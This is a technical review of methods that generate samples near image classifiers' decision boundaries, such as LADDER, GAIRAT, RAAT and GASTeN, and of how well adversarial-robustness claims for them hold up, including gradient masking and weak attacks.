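| Attacks with no size limit fail | 80.7% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 |
| Random search finds examples that gradient attacks miss | No test |
| A larger allowed change doesn't help the attack | 80.3% accuracy at 0.01 and 80.2% at 0.03 |

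The third sign is the most serious. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry, so a correctly run attack should always succeed eventually. The 80.7% therefore can't measure the classifier's robustness. Either the attack failed for some other reason, or Sun and colleagues limited it without reporting the limit.

There is some evidence that the attack itself was weak. It left the ordinary MNIST network, which had no defence, with an accuracy of 32.6%. Masking can't explain this, so the attack probably had too few steps or poor settings in at least some of the experiments. On CIFAR-10, however, it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.1%, which suggests that retraining with BCGAN did change something the attack depended on.

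The MNIST results are also suspicious at large perturbations. Accuracy was 97.3% when FGSM could change every pixel by 0.4. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that no classifier can beat guessing at 0.5, because every digit can become the same grey square. If 97.3% were the true accuracy at 0.4, it would have to fall to about 10% by 0.5.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several further checks:

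- Design an attack for the particular defence instead of relying on standard settings.
- Double the number of attack steps and see whether more attacks succeed.
- Try an attack that sees only predicted labels.
- Make adversarial examples for a similar undefended network and test whether they fool the defended one.
- Plot accuracy against the size of the change until accuracy reaches zero.

Sun and colleagues reported none of these. They ran PGD for 40 steps on MNIST but only 8 on CIFAR-10, where such attacks generally need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge. The checklist appeared shortly before their paper, but they already knew the work of Athalye and colleagues, which they cite to explain why other defences had failed.

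No one seems to have published a re-evaluation of BCGAN. *HAD-GAN* (2019), which proposes another GAN-based defence, mentions it as earlier work. The closest case is GAIRAT, a method from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which also puts more emphasis on the boundary by giving a training image more weight if PGD needs few steps to change its predicted class.

GAIRAT's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 53.8%, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 while computing the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%, so it kept some robustness but lost its apparent advantage. The same change made the attack weaker against standard adversarial training.

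GAIRAT's masking was also hard to notice, because even 200 steps of ordinary PGD barely reduced its accuracy. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't catch every case, so passing them wouldn't have proved BCGAN robust. A quick first test would be to make adversarial examples for the original classifier and try them on the retrained one. This needs no gradients from the retrained classifier, so masking can't block it.

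## LADDER and whether boundary samples make classifiers robust

LADDER generates boundary samples by altering the features that the target classifier computes from real images, then retrains the classifier on those samples. The Boundary Conditional GAN also retrains the classifier on such samples, but its very high accuracy under attack probably reflects masked gradients. As a control, LADDER's experiments move the features in a random direction instead of towards the boundary. Together with later work on adversarial training, these experiments help to show whether boundary samples are useful because they are close to the boundary.

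### Moving features across the boundary

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, introduced the method under the name LAD. The same three researchers developed it further in *LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022). Both versions follow the same steps:

1. Pass images through the trained classifier and record the features $z$ at one of its later layers. For LeNet, a small MNIST network, these are the 500 numbers that enter the last layer.
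2. Train a decoder $G$ to rebuild each image from its features.
3. For a pair of classes, fit a linear SVM to the features of some example images. Its flat surface stands in for the decision boundary, and the normal $d$ is the direction perpendicular to it.
4. Move the features of an image along that direction and decode the result: $\hat{x} = G(z + \epsilon\, \beta \odot d)$. Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the move, $\beta$ is a list of attention weights and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
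5. Train the classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and decoded ones, giving each decoded image the label of the image it came from.

The attention weights are meant to make the move larger in the features that matter most for crossing the boundary. A small convolutional layer computes a number for each feature, tanh squeezes it to between $-1$ and 1, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights depend on the image, so two images of the same class can move in slightly different directions.

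The SVM is an odd choice when the features come from the layer just before the last. The boundary between two classes is already flat there, as in DeepDIG's networks, and its normal is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. An SVM fitted to 400 images, as in LADDER, only approximates that normal. Zhou and colleagues justify the SVM with a theorem that a network's last layer approaches an SVM as its training loss approaches zero. An approximation makes more sense for LAD's house-number classifier, whose features came from an earlier layer.

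### How far one direction can spread the samples

Moving features along a normal to the boundary changes their distance from the boundary but not their position along the boundary. If the attention weights are all equal, two images that start at different positions along the boundary stay exactly as far apart in that direction. The samples are therefore spread along the boundary in the same way as the training images, as they are when an attack moves each point in the two-cloud example horizontally.

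The attention weights loosen this restriction only slightly. Because tanh limits the softmax's inputs to between $-1$ and 1, the largest weight can be at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the smallest, so $\beta \odot d$ is never more than about 50 degrees from $d$. By comparison, two random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. Every image in a class pair therefore moves in broadly the same direction.

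The number of samples is also small for a 499-dimensional surface. One LAD experiment used 50 images of each digit and generated one sample from each image toward each of the nine other digits, for a total of 4,500. Each of the 45 boundaries between pairs of digits therefore had 100 samples, 50 from each side.

Closeness is not guaranteed either, because $\epsilon$ is the same for every image. In the two-cloud example, moving every point of the right-hand cloud 2 to the left centres the cloud on the boundary, but only about 8% of the points end up within 0.1 of it. When the last layer is linear, one could instead calculate the right $\epsilon$ for each image. If $v$ is the true normal and $g$ is the current gap between the logits, the features reach a tie at

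$$\epsilon = -\frac{g}{v \cdot (\beta \odot d)}.$$

Even then, the decoded image might not be on the boundary, because the features the classifier computes from it can differ from those the decoder received. LAD's adversarial examples are the images for which the two sets of features lead to different predictions.

One variant of LADDER adds random noise to $d$, which should spread the samples more widely. Zhou and colleagues ranked the trained networks on clean images and on each attack, then averaged the ranks. The noisy variant had a worse average rank than plain LADDER on all three data sets where they tried it: 5.00 against 3.29 on MNIST, 5.86 against 3.71 on house numbers and 5.43 against 3.29 on faces. Noise can also make the decoded images less realistic or move them away from the boundary, so these results don't show that wider coverage is harmful.

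### LAD's results with tiny moves

Training on LAD samples with a mixture of move sizes raised LeNet's accuracy on MNIST from 1.8% to 21.7% under FGSM and from 0.6% to 9.4% under PGD, when both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The gains were smaller on house numbers, where accuracy under PGD rose from 30.4% to 32.6%. On CelebA, where the task was to tell smiling faces from others, accuracy under PGD fell from 12.3% to 11.8%.

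In LAD's illustrated example, a zero becomes hard to tell from a five when the size of the move, $\epsilon$, is 9 to 11. But the version that did best on clean MNIST digits used $\epsilon = 0.1$, so its samples were little more than reconstructions of the original images. That version also raised accuracy from 41.7% to 49.6% on FGSM examples made for a different network, and from 29.9% to 35.9% on PGD examples. Closeness to the boundary can hardly explain those gains. As $\epsilon$ grew and the samples became more ambiguous, clean accuracy fell.

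Another problem with LAD's clean accuracy is that Zhou and colleagues made the training samples from 500 MNIST test images, then measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images. Accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.34%, a gain of 21 images. The original network probably misclassified only about four of the 500, so memorising them would not account for the whole gain, but a fair comparison would have used separate images for training and testing.

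### LADDER and the random-direction control

LADDER's main tests use adversarial examples made for another network, because Zhou and colleagues study attackers who can't see inside the classifier. One of the attacks is AutoAttack, which combines four methods: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a search for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. Researchers normally run AutoAttack directly on the classifier being tested, which is a much harder test. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and on the transferred examples.

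| Data set | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 29.9 | 99.6 |
| MNIST | Random direction | 99.0 | 56.9 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | LADDER | 99.1 | 49.2 | 99.4 |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 93.9 | 17.2 | 54.6 |
| House numbers | Random direction | 90.1 | 16.4 | 53.9 |
| House numbers | LADDER | 91.7 | 16.8 | 62.0 |
| Faces | Ordinary | 91.4 | 13.9 | 49.3 |
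| Faces | Random direction | 91.1 | 24.7 | 55.1 |
| Faces | LADDER | 92.0 | 27.6 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.0 | 56.9 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LADDER | 85.9 | 60.2 | 47.8 |

A random step in a space of hundreds of dimensions gets almost no closer to the boundary, so the random version should have gained very little if closeness were responsible for LADDER's gains. On MNIST, however, the random version did better than LADDER against PGD, and the two had the same average rank. LADDER had a better average rank on house numbers and faces, so its direction may help there, but the results for individual attacks are mixed. The transferred AutoAttack examples are weak evidence about robustness on MNIST, because they barely lowered the accuracy of even the ordinary network.

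Zhou and colleagues also attacked the MNIST networks directly. Under PGD, LADDER kept 9.0% accuracy and the random version kept 8.5%, while a network trained on FGSM examples kept 76.3%. Under FGSM, LADDER kept 19.6% and the random version kept 25.8%. The Carlini–Wagner attack can't have been working properly, because it left even the undefended network with 96.9% accuracy, so its results aren't useful for judging the defenses.

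Ordinary adversarial examples were also more useful on CIFAR-10. A network trained on Carlini–Wagner examples had 84.5% clean accuracy, almost the same as LADDER, but 79.5% on the transferred PGD examples and 77.6% on those from AutoAttack.

LADDER's samples reach places that other attacks miss. The MNIST network trained on PGD examples classified only 67.7% of LADDER's adversarial images correctly, slightly fewer than the undefended network's 69.8%, while the network trained on LADDER's samples classified 98.2% correctly. Each kind of training protects best against its own kind of sample, which supports Sun and colleagues' argument that a single attack finds only some of a classifier's weaknesses. But adding a second narrow set of samples still leaves gaps between the two sets.

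### Blending images that an attack can flip

*Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents another approach, CODA, which generates near-boundary data during adversarial training. Chen and colleagues designed it because attacks succeed on fewer and fewer of the training images as training progresses. CODA uses information from each pass through the data to generate more images near the boundary for the next.

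*Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes what is evidently an earlier version, known as GIF, and gives the details. During each pass, GIF records the images for which PGD changed the network's answer. In the next pass it picks random pairs of these and averages them:

$$\bar{x} = \tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12 x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \tfrac12 y_i + \tfrac12 y_j.$$

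Each blended image's label is split equally between the two original classes. PGD then attacks the blended images, and the network trains on the results. About 90% of the blended images were "attackable", meaning that PGD could push them into a class that neither original image belonged to.

Chen and colleagues treat attackable images as close to the boundary, but they don't measure the distance. Any clustering among the attackable images also carries over to the blends, so if most of the attackable images are cats and dogs, most of the blends are too.

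The experiment controls the amount of data well, since standard adversarial training used 128 original images per batch and GIF used 64 originals and 64 blends. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, GIF raised accuracy under PGD from 51.1% to 53.6%. Under AutoAttack, this time run directly on the network, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.9%. A larger network improved from 51.0% to 51.9%. With a faster, one-step form of adversarial training, GIF lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 43.7% to 41.9%.

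Most of the improvement under PGD therefore disappeared under the stronger test. Part of the remaining improvement may come from blending itself. Chen and colleagues compared GIF with blends of randomly chosen images and found that GIF gave higher accuracy under PGD. However, the random blends also used varying proportions instead of equal halves, so the two methods differed in both the choice of images and the proportions.

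### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

GAIRAT gives a training image more weight if PGD can flip it in few steps. The reason, according to *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, is that even large networks lack the capacity to fit the neighbourhood of every training image. If $\kappa$ out of $K$ PGD steps leave the predicted class unchanged, one version of the weight is

$$w = \tfrac12\big(1 + \tanh(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K))\big),$$

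where $\lambda$ adjusts how sharply the method favours nearby images. With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, an image that the attack flips at once has a weight of almost 1, and one that survives five steps has a weight of 0.5. An image that survives all ten has a weight of about 0.00005, so the network nearly ignores it.

Hitaj and colleagues removed GAIRAT's reported advantage with an attack that multiplies the logits. They tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100 and found that 10 lowered accuracy the most. A longer attack with that multiplier and five random restarts reduced GAIRAT's accuracy only slightly further, to 43.3%.

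Chen and colleagues trained the same large network with GAIRAT and with standard adversarial training. GAIRAT had higher robust accuracy under PGD (56.7% against 53.7%) but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack (42.3% against 51.0%). Concentrating on images near the boundary therefore seems to have lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by almost nine points.

Other methods do the opposite and weaken the attack or soften the labels near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for both approaches on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL, which also gives images near the boundary more weight, had accuracies of 37.7% and 39.6%. Of the methods that take the opposite approach, MMA, which adapts the size of the attack to each image, had 37.2%, and TE, which discourages overconfident predictions on hard images, had 50.1%. The methods differ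 in too many other ways for these figures to show which approach is better.

### Varying the attack near the boundary and away from it

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more direct experiment. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training for 100 passes through the data, normally letting the attack change each pixel by up to 8/255. They left misclassified images unperturbed. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary sample if an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could change its predicted class.

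They then reduced the perturbation limit for one group to 0.8/255 or, in separate runs, to zero, while leaving the other group at full strength. Reducing it for the boundary samples hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for the non-boundary samples caused a large loss of robustness.

This fits the failure of GAIRAT, which almost ignores the images that turned out to matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that a full-strength attack on an image near the boundary only makes the boundary more complicated, without producing a pattern that the network can apply to new images.

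The experiment doesn't show that generated boundary samples are useless. Wang and colleagues call a training image a boundary sample if it starts near the boundary, but the network trains on the image after the attack has moved it. If the boundary is locally flat and PGD moves each image the full 8/255 straight towards it, an image that starts 0.5/255 away ends up 7.5/255 past the boundary. An image that starts 7/255 away counts as a non-boundary sample, but it ends up only 1/255 past. The vital non-boundary group may therefore have supplied most of the training inputs that were actually close to the boundary.

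The experiment also varied the strength of the attack on boundary samples while keeping their number fixed. Even when unperturbed, these images stayed in the training set and still influenced the boundary. If they were a small share of the data, changing them would have less effect than changing the rest. A fairer comparison would weaken the attack on the same number of randomly chosen non-boundary images.

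Wang and colleagues used the finding to design a method called RAAT. It limits the attack on boundary samples to 0.8/255 and adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, RAAT makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both. The term trains the network to make its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

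On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%, averaged over three runs. With a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. Both parts of the method reportedly contributed to the improvement. The gains are small, but they come from weakening the attack near the boundary, whereas GAIRAT would increase the attack's influence there.

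### Synthetic images that are not aimed at the boundary

Much larger gains have come from generating more training images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training set and added their output to adversarial training. Their best network reached 66.1% robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255, about nine points more than the best earlier method without outside data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised this to 70.7% with images from a newer diffusion model. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack by choosing network size together with the amount and quality of synthetic data.

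None of these generators was trained to produce images near the classifier's boundary. Some of their images will lie near it by chance, and adversarial training then moves many others towards or across it. The results therefore show that a generator can be very useful without being trained to produce boundary inputs, but not that such inputs are unimportant. The networks were also larger than those used to test GIF and RAAT, which accounts for part of the difference.

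Additional real images help too. GAIRAT's original 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, which Hitaj and colleagues quote, came from a network trained with extra images that another classifier had labelled. A GAIRAT network trained without them had 42.3% accuracy in tests by Chen and colleagues. The two networks were trained separately, so the 17-point gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the extra images, but it is far larger than any gain from GIF or RAAT.

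### Separating closeness from more data

Comparing LADDER with an ordinary network can't separate these effects, because the images LADDER adds are both new and near the boundary. The same problem arises when LADDER is combined with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions. The combination beat TRADES alone in 23 of 28 comparisons, but nobody checked whether the same number of ordinary synthetic images would have done as well.

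A better experiment would make a large pool of images with one generator and sort them by the target classifier's probability gap. One network would train on images with a small gap, another on images with a large gap and a third on a random selection. All three would need the same number of images, the same mix of classes, the same attack during training and labels of equal quality. People would have to check the images, since those near the boundary are more likely to be ambiguous or malformed.

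Because the boundary moves during training, the experimenters would have to reselect the small-gap images periodically. They should also record each image's gap after the attack, since the network trains on the attacked image.

Repeating the comparison with different amounts of data would measure how much closeness to the boundary helps. If 50,000 near-boundary images gave the same AutoAttack accuracy as 500,000 random ones, closeness would be as useful as a tenfold increase in data. If both kinds of images gave the same accuracy at every dataset size, closeness would make no difference.

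Testing whether coverage itself improves robustness requires comparing two sets of samples that are equally close to the decision boundary, one clustered and the other spread out. LADDER's noisy variant comes nearest to this comparison, but it also changed the samples' closeness to the boundary and their image quality.

Detecting small differences would also require repeated training runs. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training on ResNet-18 varied by about 0.37 points between runs. If 0.37 is the standard deviation, it would take about five runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as GIF's 0.66 points at the usual 5% significance level.

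## GASTeN and the share of images that reach the boundary

GASTeN trains a GAN to produce realistic images that a target classifier is unsure about. Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *GASTeN* to give people insight into a classifier's boundary, not to make the classifier more robust. One use for the images is in a model card, a short standard document that describes how a model behaves. A reader of the card would assume the images are typical of the whole boundary, so it matters whether they all come from one part of it.

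### The confusion distance

Training has two stages. A GAN first learns to imitate real images of two classes, such as fives and threes. The target classifier $C$, which returns the probability of one of the two classes, then enters the generator's loss:

$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\, \big|C(G(z)) - \tfrac12\big|.$$

The second term contains the confusion distance, which is 0 on the decision boundary and 0.5 where the classifier is certain. Its mean over a set of generated images is the average confusion distance (ACD). The weight $\alpha$ balances closeness to the boundary against realism, and values of 20 to 30 lowered the ACD most in the original tests.

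The ACD is a coarse measure even of closeness. If half the images are exact ties and the classifier is certain about the other half, the ACD is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if every image has a probability of 0.75.

The confusion distance does not spread samples along the boundary. Only the discriminator, which keeps training during the second stage, can do that, and a larger $\alpha$ reduces its relative influence.

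If the GAN loss behaved like the KL divergence in the earlier derivation, the best output would be the data density multiplied by $e^{-\alpha|C(x) - 1/2|}$. With $\alpha = 20$, this factor is about 22,000 times smaller for an image the classifier is certain about than for an image on the boundary. Nearly all the output should then lie close to the boundary, but in practice most of it did not.

### The Gaussian loss

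Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2024) changed both the network and the loss in *GASTeNv2*. GASTeN is based on DCGAN, a standard convolutional design, but it used fully connected layers at the start of the generator and the end of the discriminator. GASTeNv2 restores the convolutional layers there. It also replaces the confusion distance with a Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha \left( \tfrac12 \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(C(G(z)) - \tfrac12)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right).$$

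(The 2024 paper prints the formula without the outer brackets, which would leave $\alpha$ multiplying only a constant. The group's 2025 paper includes them.)

Teixeira and colleagues describe this loss as aiming for a bell-shaped distribution of probabilities centred on 0.5, whose width the user can choose. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, they expect about 68% of the images to have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. But $\sigma^2$ is fixed before training, so the first term in the brackets is a constant and has no effect on the generator. What remains is

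$$\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}\,\big(C(G(z)) - \tfrac12\big)^2,$$

a squared distance to 0.5 with a weight in front. This is smallest when every output has a probability of exactly 0.5. If the probabilities did follow the intended bell curve, the squared term would average $\alpha/2$, which is worse than the zero it reaches when they are all identical. Any spread in the probabilities has to come from the GAN loss.

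Halving $\sigma^2$ therefore has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$, so the two are effectively a single setting. The experiments combined three values of $\alpha$ (0.5, 0.8 and 1) with two of $\sigma^2$ (0.01 and 0.005). Two of the six combinations give the same loss, with a weight of 50 on the squared distance.

Images with different probabilities can still all be near the same part of the boundary. For example, a hundred images could have a hundred different probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 and all lie on one short line that crosses the boundary at a single point.

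The slope of the new loss does vary with an image's distance from the boundary. Let $u$ be the classifier's logit gap, so that the probability is $p = \sigma(u)$, where $\sigma(u)$ is the logistic function, not the width above. The table gives the size of each loss term's slope with respect to $u$.

| Probability $p$ | Confusion distance, $\alpha = 25$ | Gaussian loss, $\alpha = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.005$ |
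|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The confusion distance pulls images toward the boundary most strongly when they are already almost on it, while the Gaussian loss stops pulling on those images and pulls harder on ones farther out. Both pulls nearly vanish when the classifier is very confident about an image, which may be one reason many generated images never get near the boundary.

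### How many images reach the band

Teixeira and colleagues counted how many of 10,000 generated fives and threes had probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The target classifiers were three small convolutional networks with 1, 2 or 4 filters in the first layer, each trained for one pass through the data. For every combination of classifier, architecture and loss, they used the settings with the lowest ACD. The FID figures compare all 10,000 generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

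| Target classifier | Original GASTeN | New architecture | New architecture, Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 filter, 91.9% accurate | 2,620 in band, FID 5.8 | 6,756 in band, FID 20.5 | 6,613 in band, FID 26.6 |
| 2 filters, 94.4% accurate | 2,021 in band, FID 7.8 | 4,777 in band, FID 20.7 | 5,482 in band, FID 28.6 |
| 4 filters, 96.3% accurate | 1,579 in band, FID 11.8 | 4,595 in band, FID 24.7 | 5,074 in band, FID 32.8 |

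The new architecture more than doubled the yield for every classifier. The Gaussian loss raised it further for the two larger classifiers but not for the smallest. The loss used $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.005$. A normal distribution with that variance would put 84% of the images in the band, but the actual shares were 51% to 66%.

The share of images that reached the boundary mostly fell as the classifier grew. This is probably because more capable classifiers have steeper scores, which makes the band around the boundary thinner in pixel space. The same effect leaves the steep parts of a single boundary with too few samples.

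Some of the rise in FID is unavoidable, because real fives and threes are mostly clear and a set of ambiguous digits must differ from them, but this doesn't explain the whole rise. For the smallest classifier, Teixeira and colleagues also computed FID on the images inside the band alone. It was 9.2 for the original architecture and 20.1 for the new one, although both sets are equally close to the boundary by the same test. The new generator's boundary images are therefore less realistic, less varied or both, and FID doesn't show which.

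Teixeira and colleagues prefer the new architecture because it has a lower ACD and its FID hardly changes when they discard the images outside the band. The original architecture may be better for coverage, at least with the smallest classifier. Drawing more images makes up for a low yield, and each extra image takes only one pass through the generator, but this doesn't help if the generator never produces images near part of the boundary. About 26,000 images from the original generator would include as many boundary images as 10,000 from the new one, with less than half the FID.

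The comparison also uses few trained generators. The yields are averages over three runs, which differ no more than one would expect from three random draws of 10,000 images from the same generator. So the small reported errors probably don't measure how much retraining the generator would change the yield.

Mode collapse was rare. On sevens and ones, two of the original architecture's 18 runs collapsed, both with $\alpha = 30$, the highest weight tested. None of the 54 runs with the new architecture collapsed, including those with the Gaussian loss. If all 72 runs had been equally likely to collapse, both failures would have fallen among the original 18 about 6% of the time, so the results suggest, but don't establish, that the new architecture is less prone to collapse. No run collapsed on fives and threes. Teixeira and colleagues identified collapse by looking at the images, which reveals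 when a generator repeats one digit but not when it leaves out half the boundary.

### Clusters of boundary images

In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) tried to summarise a boundary with a few typical images. They used the original GASTeN on five pairs of classes, three from MNIST and two from FashionMNIST, with three classifiers for each pair. For each of the 15 combinations, they generated 15,000 images and kept those with classifier probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

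This filter removed 86% of the images on average, leaving about 2,100 per combination, and raised FID by an average of 250 points. Such a large rise suggests that many of the remaining images hardly resembled real digits or clothes. Teixeira and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.4 points for their smallest classifier with the same architecture. Gomes and colleagues trained for 10 or 15 passes instead of 40, which may account for some of the difference. FID also tends to be higher on small samples, and some combinations may have had few images left. In one case, the least accurate classifier's images were realistic overall but unrealistic near the boundary, so FID for the whole output can be a poor measure of how realistic the boundary images are.

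The next steps were as follows:

1. Take each remaining image's features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce them to between 10 and 60 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Fit a mixture of 3 to 15 Gaussians and treat each one as a cluster.
4. Represent each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others.

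Gomes and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest silhouette score. For one point, with $a$ its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The average over all points is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for clusters that overlap. The 15 combinations scored between 0.26 and 0.52. The best number of clusters was often at one end of the permitted range, about 3 or about 15, with no clear pattern, which would be odd if each boundary had a definite number of natural groups.

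Samples can get silhouette scores at this level without forming distinct groups. Suppose the boundary is a circle and the samples cover it evenly. Dividing them into three clusters by cutting the circle into equal arcs gives a silhouette of about 0.48. If the sampler instead covers only three separate 60-degree arcs, missing half the circle, the silhouette rises to about 0.78. Gaps in the coverage of a connected boundary can therefore raise the silhouette score.

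Gomes and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across the 15 combinations, the number of boundary images and the silhouette score had a correlation of −0.62, so sets with fewer images tended to form neater clusters. They suspect that noise in the generated images is the cause. Thinner coverage would have the same effect, and the silhouette score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Clusters are still useful for describing what the generator found. For sevens and ones, the medoids were more spread out than a baseline selection that included near-duplicates, and they differed visibly in the digit's tilt. All of them lacked part of the seven's upper stroke. GradientSHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, also pointed to that missing stroke as a source of the classifier's uncertainty. An engineer could follow up by testing the classifier on real sevens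 with a short top stroke. Unequal cluster sizes would also show that the samples contain more of some kinds of image than others.

A part of the boundary that the generator never reached has no samples, so it can't form a cluster or supply a medoid. An empty space between two clusters could mean that the boundary doesn't pass through realistic images there, or that the generator missed a stretch that does exist. Telling these apart requires a search by another method, started from images in or near the gap. Training several generators from different random starting points and clustering their output together would also help. A cluster from only one generator would show that the others had missed part of the boundary, though a stretch that all of them missed would stay hidden.

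### One generator for fifty classifiers

The same group's next method, AmbiGAN, aims to generate images that should be ambiguous to any classifier (Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*). It replaces the single target classifier with 50 networks that have different designs and learn from separate parts of the data, and it applies the Gaussian loss to their average prediction.

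However, the mean can be 0.5 even when none of the networks is uncertain. If 25 networks classify an image as an eight and the other 25 as a nine, all with complete confidence, the loss is zero, even though the image may be far from all 50 boundaries. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, a 2025 paper on images that people perceive differently, targets uncertainty and disagreement separately. One of its methods steers a diffusion model towards images that make a classifier uncertain, and another towards images on which two classifiers disagree.

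Teixeira and colleagues measured the variety of the images before and after adding the boundary term, a comparison missing from the earlier GASTeN experiments. They used a diversity score that is higher when the images are more varied.

| Images | Diversity before | Diversity after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nines and eights | 0.78 | 0.79 | 3.2 | 17.7 |
| Dresses and T-shirts | 0.83 | 0.79 | 11.8 | 34.0 |
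| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 17.3 | 18.6 |

Diversity fell slightly for the clothes and X-rays and barely changed for the digits, so aiming at the boundary did not cause anything like collapse. But the diversity score covers the images as a whole and doesn't measure how they are spread along a boundary.

The images were also far, on average, from the boundaries of two large pre-trained networks, with confusion distances of 0.48 to 0.49 for ConvNext and 0.33 to 0.41 for ViT. ConvNext's average probability for the class it predicted was about 98%. Teixeira and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, which would be right if the images are ambiguous. If people could easily tell the eights from the nines, ConvNext's confidence might be justified. The researchers did not ask people to label the images, but they suggest doing so as a further check.

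*Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, a poster on later work by Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, moves from small GANs to Stable Diffusion and from two classes to several. It steers the image generator towards an even split between two chosen classes, such as golden retriever and labrador. It measures closeness to the boundary with the same chosen-pair penalty that would suit the Boundary Conditional GAN better than the penalty that GAN uses. An image with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42 for the two breeds scores 0.11, and one with 0.10 and 0.88 scores 0.52. As before, this penalty selects the boundary but does not control how samples spread along it.

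### Images that are ambiguous to people

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for an image that is clear to a person. Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), took the 300 MNIST test images for which an ordinary classifier's predictions were most uncertain, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The others were either malformed or clear digits that the classifier handled badly. They call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a real chance of being correct, regardless of what any classifier predicts.

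Their generator, AmbiGuess, therefore doesn't use a target classifier. For each pair of classes, it trains autoencoders with a two-dimensional latent space. A discriminator pushes the latent vectors of the two classes into separate clusters, for example around $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, with a nearly empty region between them. Points from that region decode to images with features of both classes. Training on only two classes at a time matters because in an autoencoder for all ten digits, the path from zero to seven might pass through the fours.

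AmbiGuess then corrects for the way the decoder stretches the latent space:

1. Divide the region between the clusters into a grid of equal cells.
2. Discard any cell whose centre is not ambiguous enough, according to class probabilities that the discriminator supplies.
3. Give each remaining cell a weight equal to the norm of the decoder's gradient at its centre.
4. Choose cells in proportion to their weights, and draw a random point within each chosen cell.

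This resembles the correction for the torus, and it is one of the few steps in any of these generators designed to even out the samples. But it uses the norm of the gradient, whereas the torus correction uses the local stretch in area. If the decoder stretches one cell by factors of 10 and 1 in perpendicular directions and another by 5 and 5, their areas grow by factors of 10 and 25. If the norm is the usual root of the summed squares, their weights are about 10.0 and 7.1, so the cell that covers less area gets more samples.

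Even the exact factor would spread samples evenly only over the surface that one decoder produces. Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of digits and dropped those that failed quality checks, so their images lie on at most 900 two-dimensional surfaces in a 784-dimensional space. Using 20 autoencoders per pair still gives more variety than using one.

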